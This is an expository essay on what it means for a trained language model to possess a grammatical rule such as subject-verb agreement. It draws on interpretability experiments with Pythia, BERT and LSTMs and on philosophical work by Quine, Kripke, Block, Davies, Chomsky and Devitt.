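# What it means for a trained network to possess a rule: physical states, abstract structures and reusable features

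## What a rule is and what a trained network contains

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the start of a text. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model of English gives "are" a higher probability than "is". This matches the English rule of subject-verb agreement, under which plural subjects take plural verbs and singular subjects take singular ones. The example is a standard test because the noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is singular, so a program that copied the grammatical number of the last noun would write "is". *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the same sentence and calls "cabinet" an attractor, the usual term for a noun that could lead to the wrong verb form.

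A rule in this sense is a general condition that links many inputs to outputs by a property they share. The agreement rule applies to "The dogs near the fence" as well as to the keys example, whatever the noun. Programmers don't write this rule into a language model, but after enough training on text, the model behaves as though it knew the rule. The finished model consists of a very large collection of numbers and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them. What about those numbers and that procedure could make it true that the model has the rule? Philosophers of language asked much the same question about human speakers long before such models existed.

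### One sentence through a transformer

Language models are artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, sums the products, transforms the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well, and then they stay fixed. Activations are the numbers that the units compute while the network processes one input. If a network processes the sentence about the keys and then a weather report, it uses the same weights for both but doesn't keep the activations from the first.

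Most current language models are transformers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes step by step how a transformer works, using Pythia-70m, a very small model from a family built for research. A larger model in the family, pythia-1b, has 16 layers and processes "The keys to the cabinet" as follows.

The model first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, here "The", "keys", "to", "the" and "cabinet". (Engineers call these pieces tokens, but philosophers use that word for something else.) It looks up each piece in a table of weights and finds a list of 2,048 numbers. Each list starts a running total, known as a residual stream, and there is one stream for each position in the text. Every layer then adds two contributions to every stream:

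$$r_j^{\ell} = r_j^{\ell-1} + O_j^{\ell} + m_j^{\ell}$$

Here $r_j^{\ell}$ is the stream at position $j$ after layer $\ell$. The term $m$ comes from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. The term $O$ comes from attention, the only place where information moves between positions.

Information has to move between positions because the model predicts the verb at the last position, "cabinet", and the plural noun "keys" is three places earlier. Each layer has several attention heads (eight in pythia-1b), and each head uses its weights to compute three shorter lists from every stream: a query, a key (unrelated to the word "keys" in the sentence) and a value. The head multiplies the query at "cabinet" with the key at each position so far and converts the products into shares $a_{ji}$ that add up to one. It then uses these shares to compute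 a weighted sum of the values, $o_j = \sum_{i \le j} a_{ji} v_i$. If "keys" gets a large share, the sum consists mostly of the value from "keys". Another set of weights transforms the sum before the layer adds it to the stream at "cabinet".

After the last layer, the model compares the final stream at "cabinet" with a stored list of numbers for each piece in its vocabulary. The closer the match, the higher that piece's probability, so this comparison determines whether "are" is more probable than "is".

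A stream of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed line in that space. Grammatical number can correspond to the point's position along such a line. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found an encoding of this kind in BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in missing words. The encoding is at the subject in the first layer, spread over several positions in the middle layers, and at the verb in the last layer. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) works with a single agreement axis in models ranging from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million weights, to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. Its method steers the text a model generates by reversing the sign of the activations' position along that axis and leaving their other components unchanged.

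### Looking inside

Researchers can't identify grammatical number by looking at a list of 2,048 activations, so they use indirect methods. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether the subject is plural, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with it.

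In an intervention, the researcher goes further and changes an internal state of the network, for instance by pasting in activations from a different sentence, to see what happens to the output.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 directions on the activations of Pythia-70m, each of which is a list of 512 numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, call these directions features, though they also use the word in other ways.

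### What the rule applies to, and the rule itself

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used interventions to trace subject-verb agreement through pythia-1b, using the example "The keys to the cabinet". They argue that any mechanism for agreement must at least store the subject's number, carry it to the point of prediction, and license the right form of the verb. In pythia-1b, a small set of parts does most of this. Ten neurons at the subject position respond strongly to plural nouns. One attention head in a late layer carries the information to the last position, using in effect a single direction out of the 256 available to it. Eight neurons in the layers after that head affect the choice of verb, some favoring the correct form and others opposing it.

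The researchers measured the model's preference for the correct verb as a difference in log probability. When they set all these parts to their average activations, the preference shrank by 78 percent. When they pasted in the activations from the partner sentence, "The key to the cabinet", the preference moved 83 percent of the way to its value in that sentence. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal, so the researchers do not present this as the complete mechanism.

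In this account, "the network's representation of agreement" could mean either the information that "keys" is plural or the step from a plural subject to a plural verb. Activations carry the information only while the network is processing that sentence. The step depends largely on weights and has to be available for every sentence, including those the network has not yet processed. The information about "keys" is like the 7 that a pocket calculator holds briefly while working out 7 + 5, and the rule is like the addition, which is done by a circuit that exists before and after the calculation.

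Experiments can change either the activations or the weights while leaving the other alone. Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the plural features from the activations at a plural subject, and the model produced singular verbs. A natural reading is that the rule still worked, but on false information. Training changes the weights. Yao and colleagues tested pythia-1b and ten versions of a smaller model at various points in training. Through step 512 of 143,000, all of them got less than 2 percent of the sentence pairs right, because they favoured the singular verb whatever the subject was. By step 2,000, pythia-1b got 99 percent of the same pairs right with the same architecture.

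The line between the two is not perfectly clean, hence "largely". Weights also store facts about single words. Solinsky and Pakhomov think it very likely that the table entry for "man" already marks it as singular, which is a fact about one noun rather than a rule. No table entry could settle whether "deer" is singular or plural, so in "one deer" the model has to work that out from the context. The rule also depends partly on activations, because the model computes the attention shares that connect "cabinet" with "keys" afresh for each sentence.

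### Types, tokens and two senses of "abstract"

The activations at "keys" vanish after each pass. Philosophers' distinction between types and tokens, which C. S. Peirce introduced in 1906, explains how the same state can still occur twice. A token is a single thing at a particular place and time, and a type is a repeatable kind of thing. Liebesman illustrates the distinction in *Types and Tokens* with a note to his daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains four word tokens but only two word types, since "homework" is written three times.

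The type-token distinction also applies to states. Someone who says that pain is a physical state may mean that each episode of pain is some physical episode or, more ambitiously, that pain in general is one kind of physical state. Claims about networks have the same ambiguity. The activations that a particular machine computes at "keys" on a particular afternoon are a token, while the kind of activation that occurs at plural subjects generally is a type. Similarly, if two machines each hold a copy of pythia-1b, there are two tokens of its weights but only one type.

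Most philosophers take types to be abstract. Philosophers today mainly use "abstract object" to mean something outside space and time that causes nothing. Numbers are the usual example. Philosophers disagree over whether such objects exist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001) notes that there is no standard account of how to distinguish abstract objects from concrete ones.

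The same entry traces an older sense to John Locke. For Locke, the mind forms an abstract idea by leaving out distinguishing detail, so his general idea of a triangle is neither equilateral nor scalene. He held that the mind invents general ideas, and he did not suppose that anything outside space and time corresponded to the idea of a triangle.

When interpretability researchers call a feature abstract, they normally mean that it stays the same across inputs that differ in detail, which is close to Locke's sense of the word. Features can be more or less abstract in this sense. Solinsky and Pakhomov found one in Pythia-70m that seemed to mark only plural nouns for human beings, such as "children". A feature that marked "children", "keys" and "cabinets" alike would be more abstract, but it would still be a pattern of numbers in a machine's memory, with a location and effects on the next word.

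Much of the disagreement about whether networks have abstract rules comes from confusing these senses of "abstract". If an experiment shows that one internal state serves for "keys", "dogs" and "children", the state is abstract in Locke's sense, but it does not follow that the rule is non-physical. Some people make the opposite mistake and conclude that a network can contain nothing abstract because it is a physical device, when this rules out only objects outside space and time. An experiment can test whether a state stays the same across differences of detail, but the existence of objects outside space and time is a question for metaphysics.

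### Three views of language and three answers for networks

The philosopher Jerrold Katz divided views about what a language is into three, on the model of the philosophy of mathematics. *Katz and Postal on Realism in Linguistics* (Israel, 1991) describes the division as Katz and the linguist Paul Postal used it. Nominalism holds that a language consists of physical things, such as sounds and marks on paper. Conceptualism, which became dominant because of the linguist Noam Chomsky, holds that grammars and sentences are psychological objects and that linguistics is part of psychology. Realism, which Katz and Postal defended, holds that sentences and languages are abstract objects in the same sense as numbers.

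Stainton (2014), in *Philosophy of Linguistics*, calls the same views physicalism, mentalism and Platonism. He adds a fourth view, that languages are social practices like games and folk dances, and argues that a language has physical, mental, abstract and social aspects. Nefdt (2018), in *Languages and other abstract structures*, also looks for a mixed position.

Katz was classifying views about languages, but each view has a rough counterpart for networks. One view is that a network's having the agreement rule is a particular physical state of that network. Another is that the rule is an abstract object, and the network has it by standing in some relation to that object, such as computing in accordance with it.

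A middle answer is that having the rule depends on how causes inside the network are organised, described with enough detail left out that the same organisation could recur for other sentences and in other networks. This answer is closest to conceptualism, though it need not credit the network with a mind. Chomsky said that statements of a grammar concern "structures of the brain formulated at a certain level of abstraction from mechanisms", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011). This is Locke's kind of abstraction. The philosopher Martin Davies gave one of the more exact versions of the middle answer in his account of tacit knowledge.

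Suppose pythia-1b gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A defender of the physical answer would point to the stored weights and what they physically do. A realist would point to a rule that would exist even if nobody had ever built the model. Someone who takes the middle position would point to an arrangement in which one part varies with whether the subject is singular or plural and the verb varies with that part, whatever the parts are made of.

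## Behaving as a rule says and having the rule

All three answers assume that having the agreement rule takes more than producing the right verbs. The philosopher W. V. Quine questioned this assumption about human speakers, and his challenge applies equally to networks.

### Quine's schoolboys and Chomsky's reply

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two Danish schools that teach English from different grammar books. One book follows the Latin grammarians, and the other uses a streamlined system by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Quine supposed that the two systems are extensionally equivalent, which means they count exactly the same infinite set of sentences as well-formed, and that the boys all end up sounding alike. Both systems *fit* every boy's speech, because both describe it correctly, but each system *guides* only the boys who learned it.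 For Quine, guiding is causal, and a rule guides only a person who knows it and can state it. Both systems also fit the speech of native English speakers but guide none of them, much as the law of falling bodies fits a stone.

Chomsky and his followers wanted something between fitting and guiding. They held that native speakers unconsciously have one system of rules and not another, even if the two are equivalent. Quine asked what evidence could support this. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. Speakers' judgments about which sentences are well-formed can't decide between the two. Asking speakers for the "real" parts of the sentence doesn't help either, because nobody has yet explained what makes a part real. Quine did allow that the transformations or inferences speakers accept might be evidence for one grammar over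 the other.

Ludlow (2011), in *The Philosophy of Generative Linguistics*, describes two short grammars that produce the same sentences, including "Smith sees every dog". One groups "sees" with "every dog", and the other groups "Smith" with "sees". Linguists have evidence about such groupings beyond lists of acceptable sentences. For example, they explain the two meanings of "Flying planes can be dangerous" by giving it two structures. They also use where an adverb such as "often" can go as evidence of where one phrase ends and the next begins.

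According to Ludlow, Chomsky replied that Quine had only rediscovered the underdetermination of theory by evidence, which is normal in science. Several theories usually fit the data at hand, so scientists look for more. A linguist can ask which grammar best explains how children learn the language, how brain damage impairs it and how people process sentences. If two grammars remain, the linguist can prefer the simpler one.

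King's *Quine and Chomsky* reports a general consensus that Chomsky's reply to Quine succeeds, but disputes it. The reply does succeed against anyone who concludes that no grammar is the right one merely because the sentences fit two grammars. But Quine also wanted to know what it would be for a speaker to have one grammar rather than the other. Data about brain damage bear on that question only if the grammar describes something in the brain that damage could disrupt. Chomsky's reply therefore needs an account of how the divisions in a grammar correspond to the parts of a mechanism, which Davies later offered. The appeal to simplicity is weaker, since the shortest grammar may not be the one the speaker has.

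### Plus, quus and a network with known weights

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a problem that more evidence of this kind would not obviously solve. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant a different function, "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

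Every sum the person has done so far fits both addition and quus, and under quus the answer should have been 5. The suggestion that the person meant quus is absurd, but Kripke's sceptic asks which fact about the person makes it false.

Quine's two grammars give the same result for every sentence, whereas plus and quus give different answers to a sum that hasn't come up before. The sceptic also asks what fact constitutes meaning plus, not which hypothesis the evidence favours. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes this constitution demand from a normativity demand, that the fact explain why the person *should* answer 125. A disposition to answer "125" seems not to meet the normativity demand, because people also have dispositions to make mistakes.

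Kripke gave two reasons to doubt that even a machine has a definite program, both of which Ludlow quotes. A physical machine handles only finitely many numbers, so indefinitely many programs fit everything it can do. Machines also break down, and whether a melted wire counts as a fault depends on what the designer intended. Ludlow imagines a computer with no known designer that falls from the sky. Engineers work out its program, but then a wire melts and its behaviour changes. The engineers call this a malfunction, while the sceptic says the machine was built to do it.

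Part of this problem does not arise for a network whose weights are all known, because the weights and the procedure for using them determine its output for every text it can take in, whether or not anyone has tried it. Anyone who has the weights of pythia-1b can run it on a new sentence and see which verb it gives the higher probability. A researcher can therefore check whether the model follows a quus-like rule, under which plural subjects take plural verbs except for "walruses".

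But the model can process only texts of limited length, while the English rule has no such limit, so many rules match the model on every text it can process and differ on longer ones. Errors are a harder problem. Pythia-1b still got a few test pairs wrong once it had become good at agreement. One could say that it had the agreement rule and sometimes made mistakes, or that it perfectly followed a more complicated rule with exceptions for those pairs. The weights produce the same outputs under either description. A chip that multiplies two numbers wrongly is malfunctioning, because engineers intended it to multiply correctly. But nobody wrote the model's grammar, and training rewarded the model for predicting text that contains people's own agreement errors.

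According to Ludlow, Chomsky conceded that there is no fact about which program a computer is running, but held that there are such facts about natural objects, including the human language faculty. Ludlow doubts that this distinction will hold, because it would be odd if there stopped being facts about our grammar once we discovered that Martians had engineered it. A trained network also fits the distinction poorly, because it is an artefact whose grammar nobody designed. Ludlow also argues that the same scepticism would threaten claims about the structure of crystals and genes. Following the philosopher Scott Soames, he adds that the physical facts may determine which rule someone follows even if nobody can work out the rule from them.

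This seems enough to explain what a network does, but not to say what it ought to do. Whether "a rule with slips" is the better description may depend on what causes the errors. The description fits if one part of the network handles agreement and another sometimes interferes with it. Without that division, the more complicated rule may be just as good. English speakers set the standard by which "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" counts as a mistake.

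### A machine that looks everything up

Even a complete record of a network's outputs would not show that it had a general rule. The philosopher Ned Block made this point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints its next line.

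A version for subject-verb agreement would list every possible beginning of a sentence, up to some number of words, with the right verb form beside each. Both "The keys to the cabinet" and "The dogs near the fence" would have "are" beside them. The machine would never make a mistake, but nothing in it connects the two entries, so changing the first to "is" would leave the second as it was. The machine does follow one general procedure, finding the matching entry, but that procedure doesn't involve subjects or plurals.

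Nobody could build such a table for English, but Block's argument requires only that one be possible in principle. The table's size matters for real networks, because a billion weights can't store a separate answer for every sentence beginning that pythia-1b might receive. The model must therefore treat many inputs alike. This doesn't show that it has one rule for all of them, and researchers have found memorised material inside real models.

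### Three grades of having a rule

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, follows Davies in distinguishing three ways of having a rule. The weakest is conformity, where behaviour matches the rule, whatever produces it. Block's machine conforms to the agreement rule. So do both groups of Danish schoolboys, and each group also conforms to the other's rules. Budding's own example is a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. It conforms to a rule about pointy and floppy ears, and also to one about slitted and round pupils.

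The strongest grade is explicit knowledge, in which the system stores a statement of the rule and consults it. Older AI programs such as Cyc worked this way, using a database of statements that programmers had written. Tacit knowledge falls between this and merely behaving as the rule says. The system stores no statement, but its internal causes are organised as the rule describes, so that a single component operates in every case the rule covers. Budding argues that language models can have knowledge of this kind.

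Being able to state a rule on request differs from all three, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient for using the rule. Most English speakers could not state the rules that linguists attribute to them, and some of the small networks described below had a vocabulary of 66 words, none of which meant "noun" or "verb". Conversely, a learner of English can recite the agreement rule and still say "the keys is". A language model's training data includes grammar books, so it could reproduce "plural subjects take plural verbs" as it would any other familiar sentence, without this affecting the verbs it produces. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, suggest that a model may answer questions about grammar with an entirely different system from the one it uses to write ordinary text. They don't test this, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat a model's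 explanation of its grammar as evidence of how it chose a verb.

### Training networks on sentences that fit two rules

Experimenters can create Quine's situation by training a network on examples that fit two rules and then testing it where the rules give different answers. The usual task is to turn a statement into a question, such as "My walrus can giggle" into "Can my walrus giggle?" Either of two rules would produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary (a verb such as "can", "will" or "does") to the front. The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, which requires grouping the words into phrases. For "My walrus that will eat can giggle", the hierarchical rule gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" and the linear rule gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?"

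In his argument from the poverty of the stimulus, Chomsky claimed that children rarely if ever hear questions that would reveal the hierarchical rule, yet consistently settle on it, so they must be born with a constraint that favours it. Other linguists dispute how rare such questions are.

In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) tested whether networks without such a constraint would learn the hierarchical rule anyway. They used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time while updating a list of numbers. Each network learned to copy some sentences and turn others into questions, from 120,000 examples in a small artificial version of English. During training, sentences with a relative clause after the subject, like the one about the walrus that will eat, appeared only in the copying task. The experiment covered three types of recurrent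 unit, each with and without attention, and two versions of the language, one of which had subject-verb agreement. McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained 100 networks for each combination, starting from different random weights, for a total of 1,200.

On new sentences of familiar kinds, five of the six designs got more than 94 percent exactly right. On the withheld kind, even the best design got only about 13 percent of the questions exactly right, so the researchers checked only the first word, which is enough to tell the two rules apart. Only one design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) with attention, began questions with the main verb's auxiliary much more often than with the first auxiliary. The GRU without attention moved the first auxiliary to the front almost every time, as did most networks with the third type of unit, the LSTM. However, one LSTM with attention matched the hierarchical rule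 almost perfectly, although it had the same design and training data as others that matched the linear rule. All six designs were more likely to produce the main auxiliary when the language included agreement.

Probes could identify the main auxiliary from the internal states of the GRUs and LSTMs, even in designs that usually moved the other auxiliary. Those networks evidently had the information but didn't use it to choose which auxiliary to move.

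The first-word score also makes the successful design look better than it was. McCoy and colleagues sorted the questions produced by the GRUs with attention by which auxiliary had moved to the front and which had been deleted. The networks moved the second auxiliary and deleted it from its original position, as the hierarchical rule requires, in only 3 percent of the questions. In another 21 percent they moved it without deleting anything, a mistake that children also make. In 24 percent they put the second auxiliary at the front but deleted the first, giving questions like "could his newt who giggle could swim", a kind of error not found in a well-known study of children. These networks had at most the part of the hierarchical rule that selects the first word.

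### The effect of the training objective

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, kept the ambiguous data and varied what the network had to predict. They trained small transformers from scratch on each of five objectives. Under language modelling, the network predicts every word of the statement and then of the question. Under the sequence-to-sequence objective, which McCoy and colleagues had used, it receives the statement and predicts only the question.

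Nearly all the transformers scored close to 100 percent on familiar kinds of sentence. On the withheld questions, again judged by the first word, those trained by language modelling averaged 76 percent over five random starts, and some starts reached 100. None of the other objectives averaged above 60 percent, even when the researchers varied the size and shape of the networks. Language modelling was also the only objective that did consistently well across all five tasks, including agreement. Ahuja and colleagues think this explains why *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), which used the sequence-to-sequence objective, reached the opposite conclusion from later work.

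Why would predicting the whole text favour the hierarchical rule? Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical grammar is the simplest good description of all the words together, even if the linear rule is simpler for the one word that moves. They tested the idea on agreement, with beginnings such as "my zebra by the yaks", by scoring four grammars on how simple they are (the prior) and how well they predict the training sentences (the likelihood):

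$$\log p(G \mid D) = \log p(G) + \log p(D \mid G) + \text{constant}$$

The table leaves out the constant, which is the same for every grammar on a given dataset. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Prior, 120 sentence types | Likelihood, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: verb agrees with its subject | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear: verb agrees with the latest noun | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
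| List of every sentence type | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any kind of word may follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

The list resembles Block's machine. It fits the data best but is penalized heavily for its length. With 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar scores best, and transformers trained on those data chose the hierarchically correct verb almost every time. With only 12 types, the grammar without any structure scores best, and transformers trained on those data showed no preference between the linear and hierarchical rules. The match is suggestive, but it rests on two datasets and on a measure of simplicity designed for written grammars. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) point out that what counts as simple depends on how the learner is built. They gave networks a stack memory, in which the last item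 stored is the first removed, an arrangement that suits nested phrases. One such design got every word right in 32 percent of the withheld questions, while earlier networks had typically scored zero.

These are all artificial languages. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) trained transformers on more natural text with the revealing sentences left out. The transformers' accuracy was above chance after only 10 million words, but for questions containing object relative clauses (as in "the yak that the seal can amuse") it was still close to chance after 100 million.

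### What new test sentences can settle

A new sentence can eliminate a rule that gives the wrong answer for it. The keys example counts against agreement with the nearest noun but not against agreement with the *first* noun, which needs a different test, such as "Near the cabinets the key". Sometimes no sentence can distinguish two rules. In the artificial language of McCoy and colleagues, the subject noun is always the second word, so "the main verb agrees with its subject" and "the main verb agrees with the second word" give the same result for every sentence in the language. The two rules are equivalent in the same way as Quine's grammars.

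It is also risky to infer how a network handles familiar sentences from its behavior on new ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 79 transformers to form questions. All were perfect on familiar kinds of sentence, but they split into a linear group and a hierarchical group on sentences where those two rules give different answers. The researchers also trained 270 transformers to judge strings of brackets, using examples that fit both a counting rule and a nesting rule. On strings where those rules disagreed, a few networks followed neither and checked only whether the first bracket was an opening one. They can't have been relying on this check for familiar strings, because it would have misjudged half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the check is left over from early training and that the networks suppress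 it only on familiar input.

A network may contain parts that follow each rule at the same time. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer partway through training, when it scored 30 percent on the withheld questions, and searched for sets of attention heads that could do the task with the other heads switched off. One set scored 100 percent on the withheld questions. Another scored zero on them and 100 percent on familiar sentences, as the linear rule would. The same search found neither kind of set in networks with random weights. When the researchers added training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, 10,000 in all, they could no longer find a set that followed the linear rule. Without those examples, they still found one late in training, in networks whose answers by then mostly followed the hierarchical rule.

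## The view that a rule is a physical state

When Ahuja and colleagues switched off some of a transformer's attention heads, the choice of heads determined whether it matched the hierarchical rule or the linear one. Physicalists about rules would take this at face value. If changing a physical part of a machine changes which rule it follows, then having the rule looks like a physical state of the machine, as being hot is a physical state of an iron bar. The argument for this view has two premises:

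1. If a network has the agreement rule, its having the rule makes a difference to which verb it produces.
2. Only concrete states, which exist at some place and time, make a difference to what a machine produces.

It follows that a network's having the rule is a concrete state.

The first premise reflects the difference between having a rule and only conforming to it, as Block's lookup machine does. Someone could coherently reject the premise and hold that the agreement rule only fits the output, in Quine's sense, but they could then no longer distinguish Block's machine from a network that has the rule.

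For the second premise, physicalists can draw on Quine. According to Verhaegh's *Mental States are like Diseases*, Quine held that nothing happens, not even a thought, "without some redistribution of micro-physical states". This is easier to check for a network than for a brain, because each step from the text to the probabilities of "is" and "are" is simple arithmetic that a chip performs by moving electric charge, and nothing else contributes to the result.

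Quine's principle is weaker than the premise, though. It rules out a change in output without a physical change, but it does not settle which description of the physical cause is right. A coin is a concrete thing, but a vending machine accepts it because of its weight and diameter, and would accept any other coin that shared them. Someone can therefore agree that every cause is concrete and still think the verb depends on something general that many different states share. The conclusion also covers only the network's *having* the rule, so people who think the rule itself is an abstract object can accept it.

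### Where physicalists about language put the rules

Leonard Bloomfield, the central figure in American linguistics before Chomsky, argued in the 1930s that every scientific statement must be in physical terms, so linguists should translate talk of "ideas" into talk of speech. In Stainton's rough version of the physicalism associated with Bloomfield and Quine, a sentence is a set of utterances, each a sound wave, an ink mark or a bodily movement, and a language is a set of sentences.

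Decock's *Quine's Antimentalism in Linguistics* (2010) recounts that Bloomfield based his first textbook on the introspective psychology of Wilhelm Wundt and only later became a behaviourist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that even then he may have wanted only to keep linguistics independent of any particular psychological theory. Quine credited the psychologist B. F. Skinner with introducing him to the work of Bloomfield and of Jespersen, whose grammar Quine later gave to half of his Danish schoolboys. Quine came to think that linguists, unlike psychologists, had no choice but to be behaviourists, because people learn a language only by observing and correcting one another's speech.

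In this version, the agreement rule is a pattern in what people say, or in the text that a network prints. But physical similarity doesn't group utterances the way a language does. Stainton points out that the "t" sounds in "two", "stare" and "at" differ physically, although English speakers treat them as one sound. In Thai, the difference between the first two can distinguish one word from another. Something other than the sound waves must explain why these sounds belong together in English but not in Thai. Stainton thinks the explanation lies partly in the speakers' minds.

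Michael Devitt also holds that linguistics is about physical expressions. In *The “Linguistic Conception” of Grammars*, Devitt (2013) compares a language to the waggle dance of the honey bee. Karl von Frisch discovered how the angle of the dance indicates the direction of food. Devitt calls the rules von Frisch found structure rules, because they describe the dance. The bee produces the dance by processing rules, which are still largely unknown. The processing rules must "respect" the structure rules, meaning that they tend to produce dances that fit, but they need not include the structure rules. Devitt argues that a true grammar likewise describes sentences, and all it shows about speakers is that something in them respects it.

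On Devitt's view, "plural subjects take plural verbs" would be a structure rule of the sentences that pythia-1b writes. The model must contain something that respects this rule, but only evidence from inside the model could show whether the rule is also one of its processing rules. Devitt's physicalism therefore doesn't imply that the rule is a state of the network. The rule also depends on more than ink and sound, because he holds that a sound is a noun largely by convention in a community. In *Ignorance Radicalized*, Somodi argues that Devitt's case conflicts with Devitt's own thesis that linguistics is about physical sentences, because his view of language borrows too much from Chomsky.

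Chomsky locates the rules of a language inside the speaker. In *Biolinguistics and the Human Capacity*, Chomsky (2004) describes a person's language as a state of the language faculty, a part of human biology comparable to the visual system, and calls this state an I-language. Nefdt (2025), in *The Philosophy of Linguistics*, explains that the "I" stands for internal, individual and intensional. An I-language is internal to the speaker, individual in that facts about other speakers don't enter into it, and intensional in that it is the procedure for generating sentences rather than the set of sentences generated. Chomsky calls that set a more abstract property of the state, much as the possible paths of a comet are an abstract property of the solar system. Two speakers with Quine's equivalent grammars would produce the same set of sentences but have different I-languages.

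Chomsky locates language in the brain, but his position fits awkwardly with physicalism. He thinks there has been no clear notion of "body" since Newton, and he doubts that linguists should expect to reduce their theories to the little that neuroscientists now understand. He points out that chemistry was never reduced to the physics of the 1920s. Physicists radically revised their own theory, and the two sciences were then unified with chemistry almost unchanged. For Chomsky, an I-language is a state of the brain, but linguists describe it without mentioning neurons.

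The causal argument works only if the rule is inside the network, as in Chomsky's version, because a pattern in past output doesn't produce the next verb. It also requires an account of which internal state is the rule.

### Two units that carried number

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) located part of a network's ability to choose the correct verb unusually precisely. The network was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that transformers have since largely replaced. It had 1,300 units in two layers and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The researchers set each unit's activation to zero in turn and checked how often the network still preferred the correct verb. On the hardest sentences, only two units consistently reduced accuracy to about chance when zeroed individually.

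| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb, intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject alone ("The boys") | 100% | little change | little change |
| Plural subject, singular noun ("The boys near the car") | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| Singular subject, plural noun ("The boy near the cars") | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |

The second row has the same form as the keys example. Each unit in an LSTM holds a number, $c$, which it updates at every word:

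$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t$$

Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is a new value computed from the current word and the network's previous state. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$, which lie between zero and one, determine how much of the old value stays and how much of the new one enters. Unit 776 takes in a new value at a plural subject. While the network processes "near the car", $f_t$ stays close to one and $i_t$ close to zero, so the singular noun hardly changes the unit's value. Unit 988 does the same for singular subjects. A third unit, number 1150, is active from the subject to the verb, and its exceptionally strong connections to the other two keep their gates near these values.

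The network could handle short sentences because other units also encoded grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten that encoded only the number of the latest noun. They noticed that units 776 and 988 almost always held the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb, and they suspect that these ten units interfered. This observation was informal, but evidence of this kind would favour "the agreement rule with slips" over a more complicated rule with exceptions.

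The physical details also led researchers to predict a failure that the rule alone gave no reason to expect. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", the network has to remember the number of "boys" until "know" and the number of "father" until "watches". Because so few units hold number over a distance, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, expected the outer subject to occupy them and the network to get the inner verb wrong. They found a similarly small mechanism for number in an Italian LSTM, and another for gender, and then tested their prediction on it. The network did worse than chance on inner verbs of this kind. Italian speakers also made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they stayed above chance.

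These experiments support the claim that a rule has its effects through physical parts, but neither unit can be the agreement rule. Removing unit 776 barely affected agreement with singular subjects, and during a sentence the unit stores the information that a particular subject is plural.

### Activations, weights or a disposition

If the rule is a pattern of activations, such as the values in units 776, 988 and 1150 while the LSTM reads "near the car", then the network has the rule for only a few words at a time and loses it between inputs. A person who knows English, by contrast, still knows it when asleep. A physicalist could reply that the network acquires the rule afresh with each sentence, but would then have to explain why it acquires the same rule every time. The earlier activations can't explain this because they no longer exist. The pattern may not even be the same each time, since,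 as the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky stressed, a network's pattern for a single item can vary with context.

If the rule is a setting of the weights, pythia-1b has it even when the model isn't running. Anyone who holds this view has to say which weights make up the rule. If all of them do, the agreement rule is the same state as the model's rule for forming questions and its memory of the capital of France, because each of these is the complete setting. Further training that slightly altered one weight would also replace the rule with a different one.

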